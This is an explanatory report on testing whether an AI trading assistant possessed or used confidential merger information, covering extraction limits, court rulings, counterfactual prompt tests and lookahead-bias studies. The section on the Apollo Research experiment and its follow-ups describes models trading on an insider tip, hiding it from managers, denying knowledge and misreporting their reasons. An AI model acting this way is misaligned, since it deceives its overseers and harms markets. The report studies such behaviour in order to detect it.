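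The bank must choose the code at random and plant it before training. The calculation works because a model that never trained on the code is equally likely to rank it anywhere among the candidates. Someone who picks a distinctive phrase from the file afterward has no defined set of alternatives to compare it with, and may have picked the phrase because the model already ranked it highly. "Juniper" would make a poor canary because it is an ordinary word that appears in many other texts. The bank should also keep a dated record of the code and the list of candidates, to show that it didn't choose the code after seeing the results.

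A canary has to stay out of other documents, because if employees quote it in their emails, a high score might mean only that the model trained on the emails. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the canary in a web page's code, where a data crawler would find it but few people would read it. A developer that cleans its data thoroughly might still remove it. The test also requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full, so an outsider may need a court order or the developer's cooperation.

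Owners of large collections can also watermark their text by slightly favoring certain randomly selected words. Zhang and colleagues cite research that could detect training on such text when as little as 5 percent of the data carried the watermark. A single merger file would make up a far smaller share of pretraining data.

A high canary score proves that the model trained on a text containing the code, but the model may not have retained the target's name, so the bank would still have to test whether it holds the facts.

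### Why a failed extraction does not prove absence

If the assistant never names the target during testing, the bank still can't conclude that the model does not have the secret. The investigator may have used the wrong prompt, since a model that fails to answer a direct question may still complete a sentence from the original memo. The assistant may refuse to discuss confidential deals, or a filter may block its answer. Further training can also bring back information that a model seemed to have lost.

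The number of attempts also matters. If a model has probability *p* of revealing a fact on each attempt, its chance of revealing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, a test of 100 attempts would miss the fact about nine times out of ten, and a tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. An assistant that answers thousands of employees every day would reach that number quickly.

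A model can memorize far more long passages than anyone could feasibly extract. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but within 100,000 queries an investigator could expect to extract passages covering only 12.3 percent of the book word for word. Cooper and colleagues calculate that extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand queries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

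Such a passage remains in the weights in some form, but the model does not possess it, because no realistic number of attempts would produce it. A failed test can support a limited claim that the model does not possess a piece of information. If 3,000 attempts with one prompt never produce the target's name, the bank can say with 95 percent confidence that the probability of the model producing it with that prompt and those settings is below about one in a thousand. The bank cannot extend this claim to untried prompts, though failures across a wide range of realistic prompts would make possession less plausible.

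### Two courts on what weights contain

Within a week in November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether a model's weights contain the works it trained on.

GEMA, a German organization that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court ruled on November 11 that memorizing the lyrics in a model counts as reproducing them under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). It found that Germany's exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training data but not the training itself. The judges compared the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the similarity could not be a coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*. The law firm CMS reports that the court considered it irrelevant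 that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many weights. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Mrs Justice Smith (2025) ruled on November 4 that the model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. She accepted that training on the photographs had altered the model's weights, but found that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). Getty was to ask the Court of Appeal in 2026 to find Stability AI liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

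Much of the difference comes from the evidence. The Munich court had seen ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty had acknowledged that the weights did not store its images. Getty had also dropped its claims about training and outputs before judgment, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Smith therefore did not have to decide what follows when a model can reproduce a work. The Munich court has since applied its reasoning to the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works in an altered and incomplete form.

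Neither ruling would settle whether the Juniper assistant possesses the secret, because copyright protects the way someone expresses information, not the facts themselves. A model that states the target's name and the price in its own words possesses what the bank had to keep secret, even though it may have copied nothing. It may also have copied the file's standard disclaimer, and be able to recite it, without retaining any confidential fact. The Munich court's method is still useful for secrets because the court looked at what the model could produce rather than how the weights store it. For Juniper, the bank would need to apply that method to the facts of the deal instead of the wording of the file.

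## Testing whether information in the prompt changed the decision

In version A of Project Juniper, the merger file was in the prompt when the assistant recommended the target's shares, so there is no need to test whether it possessed the information. It remains uncertain whether the assistant would have recommended the shares without the file.

The bank can find out with a counterfactual test, which compares what the model does with what it does when the information is absent and all else is equal. The test has five steps:

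1. Recover the complete prompt, model version and settings from the bank's logs.
2. Decide which outcome to count and how many runs to make.
3. Prepare another prompt that differs only in the confidential item.
4. Run both prompts equally often, alternating between them in case the developer changes the service partway through.
5. Compare how often the outcome occurs.

The result can depend on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Low Temperature Evaluations*, gave several models a chance to trade on an illegal tip. DeepSeek and Qwen made the trade about ten times as often at temperature 0.7 as at 0. Even at 0, the results varied by 3 to 10 percent between runs. The bank should test the assistant at its normal temperature, because a test at 0 could miss most of the file's effect.

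### Removing the file or replacing it

Deleting the file is simplest, but it also shortens the prompt and may leave traces, such as a cover note that mentions an attachment. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested both deletion and replacement on AI agents that traded in simulations of past US markets. In some runs the agents got no news, and in others each stock came with news about a different company, which kept the usual kind and amount of text. The equivalent for Juniper would be to replace the real file with an invented merger file about a company whose shares the manager cannot buy. If the manager could buy them, the assistant might recommend that company instead of the target, which would exaggerate the effect of removing the real file.

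A more precise edit shows more about the cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the model Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 of 30. The bank could similarly keep the Juniper file and change only the target's name. If purchases of the real target fell as far as they do without the file, they depended on the file identifying that target, rather than on its general optimism about the industry.

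Trivial edits can also change a model's decisions. In *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) ran several versions of an insider trading scenario 300 times each. Llama 3.3 traded illegally in 43 percent of runs when its fictional employer was called Meridian Partners, and in 88 percent when the name was Phoenix Asset Management. The bank therefore needs a control. It could remove ordinary documents of similar length from the research pack and measure how much the purchase rate changes. If the rate changes by 40 points, a similar change after removing the merger file is little evidence that the information in that file affected the decision.

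### How many runs to make and what to count

Researchers who test thousands of cases use few runs for each. Karvonen and colleagues generate 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They count an edit as having an effect if it changes the rate of a behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changes the rate by 15 or less. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) train models to report what their answers depended on. They rerun a question only four times without the item. If the original answer matched the item, they call the item influential when at most one of the four new answers also matches it, and non-influential when at least three do. They don't score cases where two match.

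These sample sizes are too small for testing a single disputed trade. If the true purchase rates were 62 percent with the file and 18 percent without it, 30 runs of each version would estimate the difference with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 100 runs of each, the margin would be about 12 points, and with 400, about 6.

A test can reach opposite conclusions depending on which outcome it measures. Wang's agents preferred stocks with good news, and they gave news as the reason for 29 percent of their decisions. But withholding the news changed their total returns by only −0.3 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −3.4 to +2.7. Someone who looked only at profits might conclude that the agents had ignored the news.

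For Juniper, the main outcome should be whether the assistant chooses the target. The bank should also record how many shares the assistant orders, because it might choose the target either way but double the order when it has the file. The bank should name the main outcome before the test, because if it compared 20 unrelated outcomes, at least one would probably show a "significant" difference by chance.

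### Agents that act in several steps

Trading agents keep memories and beliefs between sessions, and these affect later orders, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). Suppose the assistant reads the merger file on Monday, saves a note that the target looks undervalued, and buys the shares on Friday. Deleting the file from Friday's prompt would not remove its influence, because the note would still be there. The bank has to remove the file before the assistant reads it on Monday, then rerun every later step. Each sequence from Monday to Friday counts as one run, however many decisions it contains, because the early decisions affect the later ones.

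Tools make such reruns harder. A web search today would return news of the completed merger, so the bank must supply search results and prices as they stood at the time. An error of even a few hours can change the result, as Wang found when testing a simple rule for trading on company headlines. In a simulation that matched headlines to prices by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32 percent per trade, because it could trade at the market close on news from that evening. When each headline appeared only at its publication time and the trade took place the next morning, the rule lost 0.07 percent.

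### What the test would show about Juniper

Suppose the bank lets the assistant place simulated orders. It buys the target's shares in 62 of 100 runs with the file and 18 of 100 without it. The difference and its 95 percent interval are:

0.62 − 0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) ≈ 0.44 ± 0.12

The file therefore raised the purchase rate by somewhere between 32 and 56 points, far more than chance would explain. But this is an average over many runs, and a court would want to know about one purchase. Some purchases would have happened without the file. If the file never discourages buying, these make up 18 of the 62, and the other 44 depended on it. The chance that a given purchase would not have happened without the file, which statisticians call the probability of necessity, is then:

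(0.62 − 0.18) / 0.62 = 44/62 ≈ 0.71

*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) derives this formula. The formula also requires that the runs with and without the file have no other systematic differences, which the bank can ensure because it writes both prompts.

The assumption that the file never discourages buying is less secure, because an assistant might recognize inside information and refuse to trade. Suppose the file prevents a purchase in 10 of the 18 cases where the assistant would otherwise have bought. Then only 8 of the 62 purchases made with the file would have happened without it, and the probability rises to 54/62, or 87 percent. Without the assumption, 71 percent is only a minimum. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives the general form of this result. More runs cannot remove the uncertainty, because each run shows the assistant's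 decision only with the file or only without it.

In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) discusses a common rule of thumb from lawsuits over harmful products, which is that exposure probably caused the outcome in a given case if it more than doubles the rate of that outcome. The ratio for Juniper is 62/18, or about 3.4. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes a stricter version, in which the lower end of the ratio's 95 percent interval must exceed 2. Juniper's interval is about 2.2 to 5.4, so it narrowly passes.

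*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns that a ratio below 2 does not show that the probability is below 50 percent. If the assistant bought in 40 runs without the file instead of 18, the minimum probability would fall to 35 percent, but the true probability could be much higher. A bank trying to rebut the presumption of use in *Adler* would therefore need nearly equal purchase rates with and without the file, and some reason to believe that the file was not prompting purchases in some runs while preventing them in others.

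A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts do not attach a number to that standard, but a 29 percent chance that the purchase would have happened anyway looks like a reasonable doubt. That chance would fall to 5 percent if the assistant bought in only about 3 of 100 runs without the file. Prosecutors may not have to rule out that the purchase would have happened anyway, because the instruction approved in *Smith* required only that the information was a significant factor in the decision. A rise from 18 to 62 purchases is good evidence that it was, though prosecutors would still have to prove scienter.

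### When either of two documents would be enough

Removing one document can fail to reveal its influence if another would have had the same effect, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose the research pack contained two memos about the deal. The table shows the purchase rate if either memo alone is enough to prompt a purchase, and if the assistant needs both. It might need both if one describes "Juniper" and the other reveals which company that is.

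| Memos in the prompt | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18% | 18% |
| Memo A only | 62% | 18% |
| Memo B only | 62% | 18% |
| Both | 62% | 62% |

If either memo is enough on its own, removing only memo A or only memo B leaves the rate at 62 percent, so testing one at a time would suggest that neither had any effect. If both are necessary, removing either one lowers the rate by 44 points, so adding the two effects gives 88 points, twice the real total.

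Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divide the total so that the shares always add up. Imagine adding the documents to the prompt one by one and noting how much each raises the purchase rate. A document's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order. For document *i* out of *n*, where *v*(*S*) is the purchase rate when the prompt contains the set of documents *S*, it is:

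φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out document *i*. When either memo alone is enough, memo A contributes 44 points if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its value is 22. Memo B's value is also 22.

Equal credit seems fair, but the memos also get 22 points each when both are necessary, so an investigator cannot tell from the Shapley values alone whether both memos were needed or either was enough. The values also depend on how the investigator divides the documents. If memo A were split into two attachments, each enough to prompt a purchase, its share would rise from a half to two-thirds, although the information would be the same. The full table is better evidence than the values, but it takes too many runs when there are many documents. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations, and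 running each 100 times would take more than 100,000 runs. Investigators therefore usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which documents can be added.

If both memos are confidential, the bank can remove them together and find the full 44 points. The case is harder when memo B is a published analyst's note predicting the takeover. The bank would argue that the public note alone would have led to the same purchase, so the confidential memo made no difference. The bank is right under a strict but-for test, but a court that asked whether the confidential memo was a significant factor could still decide against the bank.

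### Scoring every part of a prompt

Sometimes nobody knows which part of a long prompt to remove. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a way to score every sentence at once. Their software deletes a random selection of sentences, calculates the probability that the model would still give its original answer, and repeats this with other selections. It then fits an equation to the results:

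logit Pr(original answer) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* was in the prompt and 0 if not, and the weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score. The software favors equations in which most weights are zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions gave accurate scores for a text of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 deletions.

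A high score means that a sentence contributed to the answer, which is different from supporting that answer. The assistant cited the target's solid earnings, and the earnings figures in the research pack support the recommendation. But if those figures scored near zero and the merger file scored highly, the stated reason would look like a poor explanation of the choice.

ContextCite has trouble with overdetermination because its equation adds up separate effects. If two memos were interchangeable, it would attribute about half the effect to each. It also scores sentences by their effect on the exact wording of the original answer, so a sentence can score high for changing the phrasing even if the recommendation stays the same. This makes it better for finding suspicious passages than for proving use, and the bank should confirm its results by removing the passage and counting the resulting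 decisions.

Other methods avoid deletions or choose them more selectively. Zhou and colleagues mention MIRAGE, which uses the model's internal activity instead. Karvonen and colleagues have an AI agent propose and test 5 to 15 edits for each puzzling response, which costs about $1 to $2 per investigation. Such an agent could test pairs of documents that a random selection might miss.

### Dependence and reliance

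Removal tests measure dependence, which means the answer would have been different without the information. Reliance means the model drew on the information in producing its answer, even if it would have reached the same answer another way. Zhou and colleagues state that their test measures only dependence, so they count a file as non-influential if it reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway.

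The 18 Juniper purchases that would have happened anyway may be cases of this kind. The assistant may have relied on the merger file in all of them, as a manager might read a tip and feel more confident about shares she was already going to buy. A use standard is mainly about whether the decision depended on the information, while a standard of awareness or knowing possession requires neither dependence nor reliance.

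Zhou and colleagues' definition is also narrower than use because it counts only answers that agree with the item. If the assistant would have recommended the target but refused after seeing the merger file, the file would be non-influential under their definition, even though it changed what the assistant did. Under EU law, canceling an order because of inside information can count as using it.

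### The Apollo Research trading experiment

In the best-known test of a language model with inside information, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play Alpha, a trading system at a fictional company called WhiteStone. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, demonstrated the test at the UK's 2023 AI summit (Fortune, 2023). Manabat describes three kinds of pressure: a manager wrote that the company needed better results, Alpha's search for promising lower-risk trades failed, and a colleague forecast a market downturn. Another employee then told Alpha about an unannounced merger and warned that management did not approve of trading on such information.

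*GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?* reports that GPT-4 bought the shares about 75 percent of the time. In about 78 percent of those trades, it did not tell its manager about the tip. After the deceptive reports, the researchers asked whether it had known about the merger, and it denied this about 88 percent of the time.

When the researchers changed the prompt to discourage illegal trades, GPT-4 made them less often, in about 8 percent of runs, but concealed the tip in about 95 percent of those trades. When they removed the email about the company's poor results, it traded illegally in 10 percent of runs and concealed the tip in 61 percent of those trades. *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?* reports no illegal trades after the researchers removed all the pressure. Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure* reports instead that no scenario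 brought the rate of trading or deception to zero.

These counterfactual tests varied the pressure and the instructions but kept the tip in the prompt. The 75 percent is therefore comparable to the 62 purchases in the Juniper example, and the tests produced no figure comparable to the 18. The tip probably caused most of the trades, because the public analysis in the scenario recommended only holding the shares, but the 75 percent alone is not enough to calculate a probability of necessity.

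Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the prompt supplied Alpha's role and goal, so the experiment does not show that GPT-4 formed its own aim to deceive. This is a fair objection to claims about the model's intentions, but it matters less to whether the model used the tip, because a tip can change a trade regardless of who chose the goal. Shkolnikov also recreated the scenario with Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, changing only whether the manager already knew about the tip. When she did not know, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. With negatively worded questions, the increases were only 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen.

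Attempts to repeat the trading result on other models have given very different rates. *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a study by Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy, reproduced the result only after failed attempts. In Henselmans and Prinzhorn's 2025 tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently refused to trade on the tip, while DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models often traded on it.

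These results may be distorted because the scenario is well known. Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, found that Llama 3.3 traded in more than 85 percent of runs with Apollo's original prompt, but in only 1 percent with much shorter versions of the same story. They suspect that the training data included the published prompt. A bank that wants to know how its assistant treats inside information should therefore write new scenarios.

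*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the scenario on seven open models, with 100 runs for each combination of model, instructions and pressure. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4 percent of runs, and teams of three agents in 68.2 percent. Both misreported the reason for about 91 percent of their trades. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models. In the teams, one agent gathered information, a second recommended a strategy and a third made the trade. Removing the tip only from the trading agent's prompt would leave its influence in the other agents' messages, so a removal test has to start with the agent that received the tip.

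## Testing whether information learned in training changed the decision

In version C of Project Juniper, the prompt contains nothing confidential, so the bank has no file to remove. An engineer cannot simply delete what the model learned from the merger file, because the same weights also hold everything else it learned. The bank could train a comparison model by repeating its own fine-tuning without the file, but repeating a large model's pretraining would cost far too much. *DatedGPT* (2026) reports that training each of its models took about 2,000 hours of GPU time, though they have only 1.3 billion weights.

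Researchers have learned more from the related problem of judging a model's forecasts of past events. To test whether a model can predict share prices, an economist usually runs a backtest. She might give the model news from 2020 and compare its forecasts with what happened next. If the model's training data runs to 2023, it may have already learned the outcomes. Economists call the resulting distortion lookahead bias. They can study it without retraining the model by comparing its forecasts for periods before and after its training cutoff, because it cannot have learned the later outcomes in training. Economists often tell the model to ignore everything after the forecast date, much as a bank might tell its assistant not to use confidential files.

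These studies of public outcomes can show that models apply what they remember, but the rates they report probably overstate the risk from a single confidential file like the one in the Juniper case. Thousands of articles may repeat a famous jump in a share price, so a model is more likely to memorize it than a merger file that appeared in training only a few times. Articles written later also describe the news and the market's reaction together, while the merger file contains only a plan, from which the model would have to infer that the target's shares will rise.

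### The recall score

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test that separates holding an outcome from applying it. In the version they revised in June 2026, they used Llama 3.3 70B, which has a stated training cutoff of December 2023. They began with a date-only recall query, which gives the model a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asks whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model has to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Since the query includes no news, any knowledge of the outcome must come from training. They then read the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers:

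recall score = P(up) + P(down)

A score near 1 means that the model commits to a direction, and a score near 0 means that it answers "unknown".

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its shares rose by as much as 318 percent the next day. When Gao and colleagues gave the model only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date July 29, 2020, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". If the same model classifies the headline about the loan as good news for the shares, that answer doesn't show whether the model relied on the headline or on information about the jump learned in training.

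A model can assign a high probability to the wrong direction, so Gao and colleagues checked whether P(up) − P(down) predicted actual returns. It did for the half of the cases with higher recall scores (*t* = 3.59) but not for the other half (*t* = −0.33). The *t* value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

This established that the model held some outcomes. To test whether it applied them, Gao and colleagues assumed that a forecast has two parts:

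forecast = honest forecast + γ × *L* × surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, *L* is how strongly the model remembers it, and γ is how far the model lets its memory into its forecasts. If γ is zero, the memory has no effect, however strong it is. Nobody can observe γ directly, but if it is above zero, the model's forecasts should be better when its recall score is high. The test is a regression:

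next-day return = *a* × signal + *b* × score + *c* × (signal × score) + error

The signal is +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the model rated a headline good, neutral or bad for the shares. The regression also adjusts for differences between companies and between dates. The interaction term, *c*, is positive if the signal predicts returns better when the model has memorized the outcome.

Gao and colleagues applied this test to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. When they ignored memory, each step up in the signal was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When they included the interaction between the signal and the recall score, the increase was 0.141 points at a recall score of 0 and 0.303 points at a score of 1 (*t* = 3.64 for the difference). Raising the recall score by one standard deviation added 0.067 points, about a third of the original 0.21.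 They also had the model read 106,994 transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predict capital spending two quarters later. The interaction was again positive, but only just significant (*t* = 2.01).

Neither interaction was significant after the training cutoff (*t* = 1.06 for returns and 1.35 for capital spending). This is weak evidence, although Gao and colleagues see it as confirmation. The recall score for share prices stayed below 0.0001 after the cutoff, so there was almost no variation from which to estimate an interaction. The collapse of the score, which had averaged 0.88 for 2020, is more convincing. The model's reading of headlines still predicted returns in 2024, by 0.44 percent per step, so it did not depend on memory alone.

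The main result could have another explanation. A model is most likely to remember dramatic days that the press covered heavily, and headlines on those days may predict larger price movements even for a reader with no memory of them. Gao and colleagues adjusted for the model's confidence in its reading of each headline, which left *c* almost unchanged, but this confidence is a poor measure of how big the news was. Giving the same headlines to a comparable model trained only on earlier text would be a better check.

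The recall score can also misrepresent what a model has learned. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as inflation rates and month-end share prices. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing on facts dated after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know the answers for facts dated up to early 2023. GPT-5, by contrast, chose the right answer for 61 percent of the facts it said it did not know, when guessing would have given about 27 percent. A model may also claim to remember an outcome it could not have learned. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a model described 10.1 percent of a set of research papers as published, although every publication decision came after its cutoff.

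Guessing can also look like memory. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2 percent. Models that could not have known most of the answers reached an AUC as high as 0.64 (guessing usually scores 0.5) because their guesses happened to match periods of strong or weak growth. The adjustment for dates in Gao and colleagues' regression removes most of this problem. A bank that asks its model about one deal has no such adjustment, which is another reason to put the same question to the original model.

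Arunkumar and colleagues found that six of the seven modern models they tested recalled economic growth better than a memory-free comparison model did. They then had the models read central-bank documents and used the readings to estimate current growth. With readings from models that could have learned the outcomes in training, the error ranged from 0.9 percent higher to 3.4 percent lower than with the memory-free model's readings. The test could reliably detect only reductions of at least 8.8 percent, so the study could not determine whether the models used the growth information they possessed.

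The Juniper bank fine-tuned its model on hundreds of deal documents, so the bank could calculate a recall score for each deal and run the interaction test on all of them. A positive result would suggest that the model tends to apply what it retained, but would not establish that it did so when the portfolio manager asked which shares to buy.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Simulated ignorance means telling a model to answer as if it knew nothing after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 of the questions came before every model's training cutoff, and the answers to the other 276 came after every cutoff. The models had to use only what was known before January 1, 2023. Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score,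 (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap. The remaining gap was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.067 and 0.097. An automated check found no forbidden information in 98.8 percent of the reasoning models' traces and 98.2 percent of the others', even though the models still did better on known events.

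The later questions could have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues looked at human forecasters on Metaculus, who scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a gap of 0.011. They contrast this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, but that appears to be the gap without the instruction. Their other figures imply an average gap of about 0.07 with the instruction, still roughly six times the human gap.

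The comparison with humans also doesn't account for timing. The people made their forecasts within two weeks of each question opening, while the models were told to answer as if it were January 2023. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would have been forecasting up to about 16 months ahead for the earlier questions and more than two years ahead for the later ones. Distant events are usually harder to predict, so part of the gap might remain even if the instruction worked.

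Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff in September 2024 but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions whose answers neither model could have known (0.23 against 0.21). This is the study's best evidence, but the details are inconsistent. The study's division of questions excludes that quarter, so it is unclear which questions the comparison used, or how many. The study also gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another.

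An example in the same study casts doubt on its labels. The study treats a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 1, 2025 as an event no model could know about, yet Gemini cited a report from November 25, 2024 that a deal was close in its reasoning. The conclusion that instructions fail to remove lookahead bias is credible, but 52 percent is not a precise estimate of how much bias remains.

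Qian and colleagues found more direct evidence that such instructions change what a model says about its knowledge more than they change its answers. They asked GPT-5 to predict each fact and state whether it already knew the outcome. Telling it to assume an earlier date reduced the share of outcomes it claimed to know from 39 to 1 percent, but its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 percent. It denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and still chose the right figure, $55.51. Its accuracy was 39 percent for facts after its cutoff, so skill and luck cannot explain most of its success. Hundreds of denials in the Juniper assistant's logs that it knew about any merger would likewise be poor evidence that the merger file had no influence.

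Instructions to ignore information work better when the question is directly about that information. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested instructions telling three models to behave as if their training had ended earlier. The instructions worked about 82.5 percent of the time for facts and 70 percent for the meanings of words, but only 19.2 percent when a later event affected the answer indirectly. A model told to behave as if its training had ended in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. If it answers 2021, it has used its knowledge of the pandemic. The portfolio manager's question was also indirect, because it was about which shares to buy and did not mention a merger.

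Reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. This test and the one by Li and colleagues measure different abilities, so their results need not conflict. A model passes the Olympics test by working out what someone in 2018 would have said, and it may use its knowledge of the pandemic to decide what to leave out. It could be very good at this and still make forecasts more accurate than an honest observer's.

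Better prompts help models answer as if their knowledge ended at an assigned cutoff. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates before answering. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on indirect questions from 50.5 to 66.4 percent, whereas asking the model to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1 percent. They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, setting the cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The model could date all of these events correctly. It gave the required "no" 72 percent of the time with a plain instruction and 89.5 percent with the best prompt. Even a correct "no" may depend on the forbidden knowledge, because a model that recognizes the name of a battle has to remember its date to know that it should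 say no.

### Leaks in the stated reasons

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for forbidden information in the reasons a model gives for a forecast. Their software splits the reasons into separate claims and finds the earliest date on which each was public. It then reruns the model with different combinations of claims to estimate each one's Shapley value, its average contribution to the forecast. The result is a leakage rate:

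leakage rate = Σ |φ*ᵢ*| ℓ*ᵢ* / Σ |φ*ᵢ*|

Here φ*ᵢ* is the Shapley value of claim *i*, and ℓ*ᵢ* is 1 if the claim became public only after the forecast date and 0 otherwise. If three claims have Shapley values of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and only the first is a leak, the rate is 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 1,942 questions from before their training cutoffs. With only an instruction to respect the forecast date, the leakage rates were 5.2 percent for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7 percent for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The measure produced few false alarms on a control group of 827 questions, whose answers the models could not remember because they came after every model's cutoff. The rates there were 0.2 to 0.6 percent, mostly from models inventing facts with later dates.

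Information also leaked in from outside the models. When Zhang and colleagues let the models search the web for pages from before the forecast date, the control group's rates rose to between 16.7 and 18.5 percent. Some pages had the wrong publication date, and others had changed since publication.

In a harder test, Qwen ranked groups of five large US companies by their share returns over the six months from December 2019, which included the start of the pandemic. It scored 0.704, compared with an average of 0.5 for random rankings, and its leakage rate was 26 percent. After it reviewed its reasons and corrected violations, the leakage rate fell to 10.3 percent and the score to 0.602, so its memory of the pandemic had probably helped it in the original rankings.

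However, a measure based only on the stated reasons misses information that the model uses without mentioning it. The Juniper assistant cited only public facts, so its leakage rate would be zero even if the merger file had caused the recommendation. The Shapley values do not solve this, because the model has the same weights in every rerun. Any effect of memory that does not depend on the visible claims therefore appears in both halves of each comparison and cancels out. We cannot determine from the leakage rate whether Qwen's remaining score of 0.602 reflects skill or unstated memory.

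### Hiding names and dates

Masking replaces names and dates that might prompt a model to recall its training data. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested masking with AI agents that traded the shares of 300 large Chinese companies. The agents could see prices and trading volumes but no news. Different versions of the test hid the companies' stock codes, the dates, both or neither.

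In one test, the model Step-3.5-Flash received only a list of stocks and the state of its account, without market data. It traded when the list showed real stock codes, with a median loss of 0.16 percent, but kept its money in cash when the list showed labels such as "asset_0006". When it had market data, the real codes led it to describe a company as a "liquor leader" or part of the "rare-earth sector", which it could only have learned in training. With codes and dates hidden, it mentioned only price trends, volatility and similar figures.

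Masking fails if a model can recognize a company from its numbers, so Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the masked stocks. The best model named the right company in one of its five guesses 10.2 percent of the time, and no model identified both the company and the approximate date more than 1.5 percent of the time.

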